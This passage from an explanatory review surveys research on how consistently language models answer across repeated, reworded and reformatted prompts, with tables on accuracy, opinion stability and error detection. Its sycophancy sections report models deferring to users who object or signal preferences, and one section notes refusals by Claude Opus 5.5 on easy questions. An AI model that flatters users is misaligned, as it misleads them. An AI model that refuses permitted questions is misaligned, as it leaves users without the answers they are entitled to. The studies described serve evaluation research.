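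At every size, rounding noise mattered only when the top tokens had similar scores. With two candidate tokens, a small shift *δ* in the difference between their scores changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*δ*. A shift of 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but moves 99% only to 99.1%. So, at least up to 12B parameters, if larger models are less affected by rounding, it must be because their top tokens' scores are further apart or their answers are shorter.

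### Ten repetitions of each question

Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM compared small and medium-sized models at three temperatures, counting a question as consistent if nine of ten answers agreed. Each response had to begin with the letter of an option, and most runs stopped after three tokens, so the models couldn't reason in writing. The table shows results on MMLU-Redux, a general-knowledge test based on MMLU.

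| Model | Average accuracy at 0.3 | Consistent questions at 0.3 / 0.7 / 1.0 | Accuracy on consistent questions at 0.3 / 0.7 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B base | 59.0% | 53% / 25% / 11% | 81% / 93% / 94% |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 64.5% | 79% / 62% / 50% | 73% / 80% / 86% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.5% | 74% / 49% / 34% | 55% / 65% / 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 98% / 96% / 94% | 81% / 82% / 83% |
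| Mixtral 8x7B instruct | 70.0% | 99% / 98% / 98% | 71% / 71% / 71% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B instruct | 82.6% | 96% / 91% / 87% | 84% / 87% / 88% |

At the lowest temperature, the small models answered 53% to 79% of the questions consistently, and the medium-sized models 96% to 99%. Higher temperatures reduced consistency much more in the small models. Accuracy on the consistently answered questions rose with temperature because only the questions on which the model was most confident still met the standard for consistency.

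Accuracy alone cannot explain the difference in consistency. At a temperature of 1, Mixtral was about 6 points more accurate than Llama 3 8B instruct, but it was consistent on 98% of the questions, compared with 50% for Llama. Mixtral consistently gave a wrong answer on 29% of the questions.

Size may not explain the difference either. Mixtral uses only 13 billion of its parameters for each token, and the two Llama sizes come from different releases. Pinhanez and colleagues also warn that the medium-sized models may have seen the test questions during training.

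IBM's Granite models provide a better comparison, because their developers tried to keep benchmark questions out of the training data. At a temperature of 0.3, the 8B base version of Granite 3.1 was consistent on 63% of the questions and the 2B version on about 25%. The 8B was also 11 points more accurate. The tuned versions can't be compared, because the figures for the tuned 2B model are identical to those for an 8B model, which looks like a copying error.

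Pinhanez and colleagues tested only small models on MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions with five options each. At a temperature of 0.3, the models were consistent on 64% of the questions on average. Medllama3, a small model tuned on medical data, was consistent on 96%, as high as some medium-sized models on general knowledge questions. Of its consistent answers, 75% were right. Mistral 7B was consistent on 79% of the questions, but only 29% of those answers were right.

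### Repetition and rewording within model families

In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) compared repeating a prompt with rewording it in three model families. Each prompt described people standing in a line, with statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends. The lines had between 4 and 1,024 people. The reworded prompts reversed some statements, for example to "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffled their order. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini used minimal reasoning, and the Qwen models used none.

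| Model | Accuracy | Same answer to identical prompt | Same answer to reworded prompt | Repeat disagreement as share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 96.4% | 87.9% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 83.6% | 72.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 94.1% | 93.7% | 85.7% | 57% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 75.1% | 67.1% | 59% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 81.4% | 78.0% | 72.1% | 73% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 55.6% | 64.8% | 57.3% | 71% |

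The larger model in each family repeated its answers more often, assuming that OpenAI's "mini" models are smaller, but it was also more accurate. As with the PromptSensiScore, accuracy limits disagreement, which can be at most 2*a*(1 − *a*) on yes-or-no questions for a model with average accuracy *a*. The last column shows the actual disagreement divided by this maximum. After this correction, GPT-4.1 is still more consistent than GPT-4.1-mini, but size makes almost no difference in the other two families. The correction is approximate because the accuracy figures count unreadable answers as wrong, while the agreement figures exclude them.

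Most of the disagreement between answers to reworded prompts also occurred when the prompt stayed the same. GPT-5-mini's answers differed 33% of the time when the prompt was reworded and 25% of the time when it was identical. GPT-5 was 18.6 points more consistent than GPT-5-mini on both measures, so its advantage was no larger with reworded prompts than with identical ones. In the other two families, the larger model's advantage was only 2 or 3 points greater with rewording than without. Subtracting one rate from the other can't fully separate the effect of rewording from the variation between repeated answers, since a model may be less certain about one wording than another.

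Training made a small model much more repeatable. Jiang and Zhai used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses, to train Qwen 3.5 9B on similar questions with other vocabulary, such as comparisons of size or age. Its repeat consistency on the front-and-behind questions rose from 64.8% to 93.7%. Its accuracy rose to 81.2%, almost matching the untrained 27B model, whose repeat consistency was only 78.0%. Robustness to wording improved much less, with agreement between reworded prompts rising to 73.3%. A second training run gave somewhat smaller gains on both measures.

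Written reasoning also helped. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to identical prompts 90.3% of the time without reasoning and 98.8% with a medium amount.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, took at least 30 samples per question to measure how much of a model's error recurs every time and how much varies between samples. They wanted to know whether highly capable AI systems would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably.

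Their method splits a model's error into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. Suppose the right answer is B, and a model picks B 60% of the time and C 40%. One can write each answer as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. The calculation then has three steps:

1. Find the average error. A wrong answer differs from the right one by 1 in two places, so its squared distance is 2. It occurs 40% of the time, which makes the average error 0.8.
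2. Find the error of the average answer, which is 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. Its squared distance from the right answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. This is the systematic part.
3. Subtract the systematic part from the total. The random part is 0.48, or 60% of the error.

Hägele and colleagues call the random share "error-incoherence". For their main results, they calculate it using logarithms of probabilities, but the squared version gave similar patterns.

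Researchers tested Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU and grouped the questions by how long the 32B model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As model size increased, the random share of the error fell on the easiest questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. A test with GPQA questions led to the same conclusion.

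The random share of error can rise even while random error falls, so these results do not mean that larger models change their answers more often on hard questions. For example, if the systematic part drops from 0.6 to 0.2 and the random part from 0.4 to 0.3, the random share rises from 40% to 60%.

Arithmetic could produce both trends. When a model chooses between the right answer and a single wrong one, as in the example, the random share for that question equals the model's chance of being right. So a model that sometimes gets a hard question right has a higher random share than one that always gets it wrong. On easy questions, improvement may remove the occasional mistakes and leave only those the model makes every time.

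The samples for MMLU and GPQA also had different solved examples in the prompt, so some of the random error comes from prompt sensitivity and would not appear if a tester repeated exactly the same prompt.

For each GPQA question, Hägele and colleagues split the samples at the median reasoning length. A larger share of the error was random in the longer samples, although accuracy was similar in both groups. Allowing a model to reason for longer slightly reduced that share in most models.

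Averaging several answers reduces only the random part. In a test with OpenAI's o4-mini, that part fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth, while the systematic part stayed the same.

### Questions with more than one reasonable answer

In an early study of consistency and capability, *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models number sequences that more than one rule could explain. For instance, 1, 2, 4 could continue with 8 if each number doubles, or with 7 if the steps grow by one. They asked for the next number and the rule in separate prompts, then checked whether the two answers matched.

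The answers matched 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4, compared with 9% to 15% for random choices among valid answers. Consistency rose with capability, but a model that could not find a valid rule also counted as inconsistent. Bartsch and colleagues used a temperature of zero, which hid some uncertainty. Text-davinci-003 often gave other correct continuations a higher probability than any wrong one, so random sampling could have produced those continuations.

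Recent models still vary a good deal when a question calls for judgment, even if they only have to pick an option. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) put eight models in international crisis scenarios and sent each prompt five times. All five answers were identical for 43% of prompts overall, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of prompts, a model chose nuclear escalation in some runs but not in others.

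By contrast, *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that total scores on a professional exam with definite answers varied by at most 1.6 points over five runs. Individual answers can still change when total scores barely do, as happened with Llama 3 8B.

Consistency also varied between models that predicted people's opinions. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party of 340 Americans. The models predicted each person's answers to two survey questions about vaccines, making each prediction ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Huang and Lee measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

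| Model | Vaccines are safe | Confidence in federal oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.970 | 0.976 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.600 | 0.769 |

GPT-5.4-mini's low scores may exaggerate its inconsistency. Alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, and chance disagreement is small when a model gives nearly everyone similar answers. On the safety question, GPT-5.4-mini's most common prediction for every respondent was either "agree" or "strongly agree", so even small changes between runs would lower alpha a lot. The temperature setting may have had no effect on this model, since it belongs to the GPT-5 family. The steadier models could still be inaccurate. Claude predicted that 34% of respondents would doubt vaccine safety, but only 4% did.

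More complex work leaves more room for variation. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), agents analyzed simulated financial data and reached a yes-or-no conclusion. Three runs on the same data agreed in 70% to 85% of cases for the commercial models Opus, Sol and Terra. Qwen 3 32B's runs agreed in 45% of cases when the data contained no real effect and 15% when it contained a weak one. Three coin flips would agree 25% of the time. Each of the models' percentages comes from only 20 datasets.

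Free-text answers can vary more when the question is more open. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), a DeepSeek model answered each of 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. Its answers were more alike on questions about what data the researchers had used than on questions that asked for explanations. The study measured similarity by comparing embeddings, so some of the difference may come from wording.

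Frontier models were much less consistent when they had to create their own categories. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, gave eight models 100 customer-support records and asked for the main reasons for feedback, the main problems and the most requested features. They asked each question ten times and measured "theme churn", the share of entries in two lists that have no match in the other list. If two lists of five themes have three in common, four of the ten entries have no match, so the churn is 0.4.

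Claude Fable 5 had the lowest churn, at 0.62, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest, at 0.88. Even Fable's lists would share only about two themes in five. But there are several reasonable ways to group the same complaints, and the figures depend on how similar two names must be to count as a match. In a second set of runs on the same records, Fable's churn was 0.55. A looser matching rule reduced this to 0.36, and a stricter one raised it to 0.81.

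Larger collections of records seemed to make the problem worse. Fable's churn rose to 0.62 with 1,000 records and 0.73 with 5,000, though the last figure comes from only three valid answers per question. Splitting the work among ten calls and combining the results did not help Claude Opus 4.8, whose churn on 1,000 records was 0.84 with this method and 0.77 with a single call.

A fixed set of categories did help. When Opus 4.8 worked from records that another system had already sorted into themes, churn fell to 0.10, and the number of records in each matching theme was the same in every run. This may only move the variation to an earlier stage, because sorting the records again could produce different themes.

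## Whether size steadies opinions, honesty and sycophancy

Most of the tests so far used questions with right answers, but people also ask models for opinions and advice, and developers test whether models are honest with their users. Size may matter less in these cases because there is no correct answer to make the responses agree. As a model learns more biology, its answers to every wording of a question about photosynthesis converge on the right one, but no amount of knowledge gives it a correct answer on whether university should be free. Developers also train models directly on when to give an opinion and when to disagree with a user, so two models of the same size may behave very differently.

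Questions of opinion have no correct answer, so if a larger model is steadier on them, higher accuracy can't be the reason.

### Political opinions at three sizes of Llama 2

The best evidence that larger models have steadier opinions comes from one model family. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) took 239 policy statements from voting advice questionnaires in seven European countries and asked models whether they supported each one. They varied the wording of the statements and instructions, and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. The table shows results for the chat versions of Llama 2 and for six students who answered 50 of the statements. The first and third rows give Cohen's kappa.

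| Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between a statement and its paraphrase | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Same answer under all six instructions | 35.9% | 51.8% | 74.8% | not tested |
| Agreement between a statement and its negation | −0.11 | −0.36 | −0.36 | −0.69 |

The gain from size is much clearer than in most of the earlier Llama 2 experiments. A model could not have got the high paraphrase score just by supporting nearly everything, because kappa corrects for chance agreement.

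But someone with a settled opinion should reverse their answer when a statement is negated, which would make kappa strongly negative. The 70B model was no better at this than the 13B and much worse than the students. It may have reacted partly to a statement's topic rather than to what the statement proposed.

Training also mattered. Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, gave the same answer under all six instructions for 66.9% of the statements, far more than Llama 2 with 13 billion.

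### Paraphrased opinion questions

A newer comparison found a large model among the least consistent. *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions with five paraphrases each. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither" at temperature zero. For DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90% of the answers matched the model's most common answer to that question. Llama 3 70B and GPT-3.5 were less consistent.

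The gap looks wider when measured by kappa between responses to the original questions and responses to the paraphrases. Kappa was 0.64 for DeepSeek and Gemini and 0.67 for Claude, but only 0.31 for Llama and GPT-3.5.

Part of this gap may come from how one-sided the answers were. Suppose a model says yes to 90% of the questions under each wording. By chance, its answers would match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match 88% of the time, kappa is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.33. A model that splits its answers evenly between yes and no would have a kappa of 0.76 at the same 88% match rate. Llama and GPT-3.5 agreed on 92.9% of the prompts, as one would expect if both said yes to nearly everything.

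Some paraphrases also changed the question's meaning. One original question asks whether higher education should be free for students, and one of its paraphrases asks whether it would be fair to remove the financial burden. A person could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second.

Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training and reasoning design matter more than size alone. That is plausible, but their experiment can't show it because they list the sizes of four of the five models as undisclosed.

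### Values and personality

How consistent a model's opinions are also depends on how much people disagree about the topic. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on about 8,000 questions and found that chat models were more consistent on uncontroversial topics, such as national parks, than on controversial ones, such as euthanasia. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were about as consistent as the human participants, but the study did not test the effect of size because small models had trouble formatting their answers.

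Base models were generally more consistent than their tuned versions, but instruction tuning usually made models less sensitive to small format changes on multiple-choice questions. The consistency measure may explain part of this difference, because it compares the probabilities a model gives to supporting and opposing a position. A base model that always gave each 50% would count as perfectly consistent without having any opinion.

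Larger models also answer personality questionnaires more consistently, though their answers still vary. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026) asked open models to rate statements from 1 to 5, presenting the statements in 250 different orders. Each prompt included the model's earlier answers. Larger models varied less, but even those above 400 billion parameters had standard deviations of more than 0.3. A model that answered 4 nine times out of ten and 5 once would have a standard deviation of 0.3.

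Steadier judgment may not explain all of the improvement. Larger models also gave more extreme ratings, which leave less room for variation. On this scale, the standard deviation can be at most 2 if the average rating is 3, but only about 0.9 if the average is 4.8. In the four models above 50 billion parameters, paraphrasing the statements caused more variation than reordering them, but Tosato and colleagues found no such difference in the 19 smaller models.

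### Sycophancy and user pressure

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to agree with, flatter or validate the user instead of giving an independent or truthful answer. Unlike a typo or a change of layout, a user's stated opinion carries information that a more capable model may be better at detecting, so size could make sycophancy worse. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer, as *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts.

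Two years later, Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BEHONEST*, got results that pointed both ways. The table shows four of their tests:

- **Biased examples:** the prompt included solved examples in which the right answer was always A. The figure is the share of its normal accuracy that the model lost.
- **Challenge:** after the model answered a multiple-choice question, the user expressed doubt, suggested a random wrong option and asked it to answer again. The figure is the share of answers it kept.
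- **Preference and persona:** the user stated a preference or described who they were. The figures are the shares of cases in which the model changed its position to match.

| Model | Biased examples | Challenge | Preference | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 82% | 73.8% | 62% | 23% |
| Llama 2 13B | 76% | 79.4% | 54% | 28% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 61.6% | 47% | 27% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 70.8% | 78% | 26% |
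| Llama 3 70B | 31% | 33.6% | 33% | 34% |

Larger models were less swayed by biased examples and stated preferences, but the largest model in each family was the most likely to change its answer when challenged. Llama 3 70B kept only a third of its answers, possibly because it took the request to answer again as an instruction to choose a different one. Under the same challenge, GPT-4o kept 94.2% of its answers, and Qwen 1.5 14B, a fifth the size of Llama 3 70B, kept 92.8%.

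Confidence helps protect an answer against a change of format, but it may offer little protection against a user's objection. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured how confident models were in their answers before a user objected. When the objection named an alternative, most of the fully trained models changed confident answers as often as less confident ones. Larger models may therefore still change their answers when a user objects, even if they have wider margins between their first and second choices.

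The same paper examined 13 checkpoints (copies of models saved at different stages of training). Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but the models largely did not abandon an answer after an objection until later training. This supports the idea that training directly shapes such behavior.

Researchers disagree about which training stage causes sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that training on human preferences can make models more sycophantic when the people giving feedback favor agreement over accuracy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces fully open models through training and attributes most sycophancy to the stages before preference training. Both accounts may be right, but for different training recipes.

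### Social cues around the same situation

*SyPS* (Huang, Fu and Ren, August 2026) tested how much a model's sycophancy depends on how a user presents a situation. Nine open models were given the same statements and personal dilemmas in eight versions. One was neutral, some made the user sound certain, upset or in need of reassurance, and one told the model to judge independently.

Their score applies the PromptSensiScore to sycophancy instead of correctness. It is the share of pairs of versions in which the model sides with the user under one version but not the other.

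A request for reassurance raised agreement by about 22 points on statements with unsupported assumptions, such as a claim that someone "does not care about what I have to say". Two other wordings of the request raised agreement by an average of 20 points, so the effect did not depend on one phrase.

Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest average sensitivity, but models of 7 to 14 billion parameters differed widely from one another. Huang and colleagues call their analysis of size exploratory. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model above 14 billion parameters, so its training could explain its low sensitivity as easily as its size could.

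As with correctness, consistent failure counts as robustness, so a model that always sided with the user would score zero, the most robust result. A model that ignored the instruction to judge independently could look more robust than one that followed it.

### "Right?" and "maybe?"

The answers of current frontier models still depend strongly on how a user asks for agreement. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat, allowing only yes or no answers. The user might ask "Is Luna the better choice?" or say "Luna is the better choice, right?" or "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" Parikh tested both options for every choice so a model's own preference would cancel out.

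Models agreed with "maybe?" more often than with "right?" in 103 of 106 cases, by an average of 27 points. Newer models tended to resist "right?". Compared with the neutral question, it raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 but lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol and 39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Despite this resistance, newer models can still be swayed by the user's opinion. When users said they had already settled on an option and then asked the neutral question, agreement rose in all but one model, by an average of 24 points across models. Claude Fable 5 agreed 32 points less than normal when asked with "right?" and 14 points more when asked with "maybe?".

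Parikh can't separate the effect of capability from that of release date, and the sizes of the commercial models are undisclosed. Open models of the same generation allow a rough comparison by size. Most of the open models in the table are mixture-of-experts models, and the sizes listed are total parameter counts.

| Model | Size | Effect of "right?" (points) | "Maybe?" minus "right?" (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
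| Qwen 3.5 | 9B | +4 | 32 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 27B | −16 | 33 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 122B | +6 | 22 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 27B | −16 | 39 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 2.4T | −5 | 26 |
| Nemotron 3 | 30B | +24 | 1 |
| Nemotron 3 | 120B | +1 | 30 |
| Nemotron 3 | 550B | −18 | 24 |

Neither effect shrinks steadily with size. In Qwen, the largest models had the smallest gap in agreement between "maybe?" and "right?", but in Nemotron the smallest model had almost no gap. Post-training seems to create this gap. Four base models showed no clear gap, while their finished versions agreed with "maybe?" 10 to 28 points more often.

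A resistant answer is not necessarily better, because none of these choices has a correct answer. A "no" might also be a refusal to choose for the user, and the test can't distinguish that from disagreement.

### Rewording tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy

Developers use alignment evaluations to check how a model behaves rather than what it can do. In 2026, participants in an AI safety course spent five days testing whether rewording such evaluations changes the results, and whether it changes them less for more capable models. They chose 14 models with a wide range of scores on an index of general capability and made 26 variations of each prompt, from typos and formatting changes to shifts in tone and framing. They used language models to check the responses for honesty, attempts to persuade the user, and sycophancy.

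The researchers had expected more capable models to be less affected by prompt variations, but found no clear relationship. They also found no sign that changes of tone or framing had larger effects than typos. In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' scores changed more when the prompt varied than when it stayed the same. The evidence that varying the prompt changed scores was weaker in the other two tests, and a variation that affected one model often had no similar effect on another.

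The one exception was hypothetical framing in the sycophancy test, which made models more sycophantic, especially the less capable ones. This link between capability and the framing's effect came largely from a few weak Llama models, and the researchers acknowledged that they had picked it out of many results. The 26 variations and three tests gave up to 78 relationships to examine, of which about four would be statistically significant at the 5% level by chance. A hypothetical question may also call for a different answer, so this framing is not a purely superficial change.

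The experiment was too small to rule out a benefit from capability. It used only two base prompts for honesty, two for persuasion and three for sycophancy, with four repeats of each variation. A model's honesty score under one variation therefore came from eight yes-or-no judgments. If the true rate was 50%, chance alone would give that score a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. Many models also scored close to 0 or 1 on the original prompts, which left little room for change in one direction.

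## What consistent answers show about reliability

People call a model reliable when it is right on average, right every time, or consistent in its answers, whether right or wrong. The invented results below, from sending four questions three times each, show how a model can have one of these properties but lack another.

| Question | Right answer | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Right every time | Same answer every time |
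|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | yes | yes |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | yes | yes |
| 3 | A | A | D | A | no | no |
| 4 | D | B | B | B | no | yes |

Eight of the 12 answers are right, so average accuracy is 67%. The model is right every time on 50% of the questions and gives the same answer every time on 75%. If it had given three different wrong answers to question 4 (B, A and C), consistency would have fallen to 50% and the other two figures would have stayed the same. A user might have been better off, because the disagreement would have warned them that the answers were unreliable.

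A tester who doesn't have the right answers can measure only consistency. How much that reveals depends on how often models repeat their mistakes.

### Right every time on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how often models are right every time. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that rename things, reorder clauses or change the picture. A variant can have a different right answer from the original, unlike a paraphrase.

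The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The main measure is much stricter, because a model must answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, with no errors in 16 answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure.

Kelly and colleagues estimated this from six answers to each question, calculating the chance that four answers drawn from the six would all be right. If five of the six are right, only 5 of the 15 draws exclude the wrong answer, so the chance is one third. A family's score is the product of the chances for its four questions, so a single wrong answer among the 24 lowers the score from 1 to one third.

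If a model is right on 97% of tries and every try is independent, it gets 16 tries in a row right 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). But if it always fails the same 3% of questions, it is right every time on the other 97%, no matter how often someone asks. The five best models averaged 97% on one try and got all 16 tries in a family right 86% of the time. That is far above 61%, so their failures must cluster on certain questions. It is close to the 89% (0.97⁴) that one would expect if a fixed 3% of questions always failed and were scattered at random among families of four.

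| Model | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in a row | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low reasoning effort | 94.9% | 97.9% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

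At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.2 Astra repeated nearly all its errors. It answered 97.5% of the questions correctly on all four tries, compared with the 91% expected if its errors had been independent. Asking again would therefore reveal very few of its mistakes. GPT-6 Luna, a small and fast model, varied much more. It answered 85% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries but only 61% correctly all four times, so asking again would expose many of its errors.

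More reasoning made Astra more consistent without helping it solve more questions. At low effort, it averaged 14 reasoning tokens instead of 204 and still got 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries, but its score on whole families was 18 points lower.

A company's higher-tier models usually scored better on whole families, with two exceptions. Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon beat the flagship Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat the higher-tier Opus 5.5 by 4.6 points. Kelly and colleagues attribute the Claude result largely to refusals by Opus. But counting refusals and other missing answers as correct for both models narrows the gap only to 2.6 points, so missing answers explain less than half of the original gap.

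These scores probably understate how reliable the models are on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had sometimes failed. More than half of the questions include a picture, and visual mistakes caused 73% of wrong answers. On families without pictures, the nine best models scored 83% to 97%. People also slip on easy questions. They got 91% of the original questions right on one try, less than the best models, and nobody tested them 16 times.

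### When agreement is evidence of truth

Comparing a model's answers across runs reveals guesses that change, but not errors that the model repeats. Suppose a model always answers 70% of a set of four-option questions correctly, always gives the same wrong answer to 10%, and picks an option at random on the other 20%. A single answer is right 75% of the time, since a quarter of the guesses are correct.

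If a tester asks each question three times and keeps only the answers that match, nearly all the guesses drop out, because three guesses match only one time in 16. About 87% of the remaining answers are right. More runs would hardly improve this, since even with every guess removed, only 70 of the remaining 80 answers per hundred questions would be right, or 87.5%. That limit depends on how many errors the model repeats, which a tester can't learn by repeating the prompt.

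Consistent errors can greatly outnumber inconsistent ones. Pinhanez and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B general-knowledge questions ten times each at a temperature of 0.3. The model was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions and inconsistently wrong on only 1%.

Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from several runs, has the same limit, because it helps only if the model's most likely answer is right. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of three runs is right 65% of the time, and the majority of 25 runs about 85%. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35% with three runs and about 15% with 25.

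Agreement across formats and wordings is stronger evidence of reliability than agreement across identical prompts, because it also rules out errors that depend on a particular layout or phrase. But an error that a model learned in training can persist through every rewording. An unchanged answer also does not show that the model processed each version in the same way. The study of 50 open models found large internal changes even when answers stayed the same.

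### Semantic entropy

Written answers are harder to compare than letters, because two answers can differ in wording and still mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a method for this problem:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a language model decides.
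3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group. In the simplest version, this is the group's share of the answers.

If a model is asked for Australia's capital ten times and answers Canberra seven times, Sydney twice and Melbourne once, the entropy of its answers is 0.80, which indicates uncertainty. If it gives the same answer all ten times, the entropy is zero, whether that answer is Canberra, which is correct, or Sydney, which is wrong.

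Farquhar and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for ordinary entropy, which treats each phrasing as a separate answer. The results were about the same for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. Farquhar and colleagues state that the method targets arbitrary errors and doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong.

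Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how serious that limit is. They called an error self-consistent if a model gave a wrong answer at a temperature of zero and 15 more answers, sampled at 0.5, all meant the same thing. They tested semantic entropy separately on self-consistent and inconsistent errors, using four models and two sets of trivia and science questions. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors but 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones.

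This failure almost follows from the definition, because answers that all match have zero entropy and no correct answer can score lower. Methods that don't rely on agreement also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more informative. One of them trains a small classifier to recognize errors from a model's internal representations. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.79 for self-consistent ones.

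Tan and colleagues also counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeating a question therefore exposes a smaller share of a larger model's mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the easy questions fit this pattern. Some errors may have moved from the inconsistent group to the self-consistent one, since a larger model may give the same wrong answer with a probability of 99% instead of 70%.

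### Mistakes that several models share

A second model can catch some repeated errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen 2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues used this difference by also giving their classifier a second model's internal representations of the answer. This raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions.

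Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness when there are few possible answers, because two models that both get a true-or-false question wrong must give the same answer. Clear examples appear in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, a July 2026 study of a professional exam on Scrum, a method for organizing software teams. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 answered 993 questions five times under each of three kinds of prompt. Their total scores hardly varied, but the study warns that such stability is not evidence of correctness.

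All three models labeled as true the statement that the product owner is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders. The answer key marks it false because the guide gives that responsibility to the whole team. The models' answer reflects how people often describe the job, and they gave it even when prompted to rely on the guide.

The answer that models agree on may sometimes be better than the one in the answer key. When asked where a team records its most important improvements after a review meeting, all the models chose the next work period's task list. The key gives the main product list, but the guide's section on that meeting supports the models' answer. When several models consistently disagree with the key, a tester should check the question before counting their answer as an error.

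Shared mistakes also occur on questions with more possible answers. On one variant from a family of spatial questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of 18 models failed at least once, and 78 of the 108 answers were wrong. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different companies gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, perhaps because their training data overlapped.

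### Steadier models can be harder to check

Larger models can be less reliable for users even as their answers become more consistent. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) argued this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, after testing 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical jobs such as reformatting data. Each task had 15 prompt templates.

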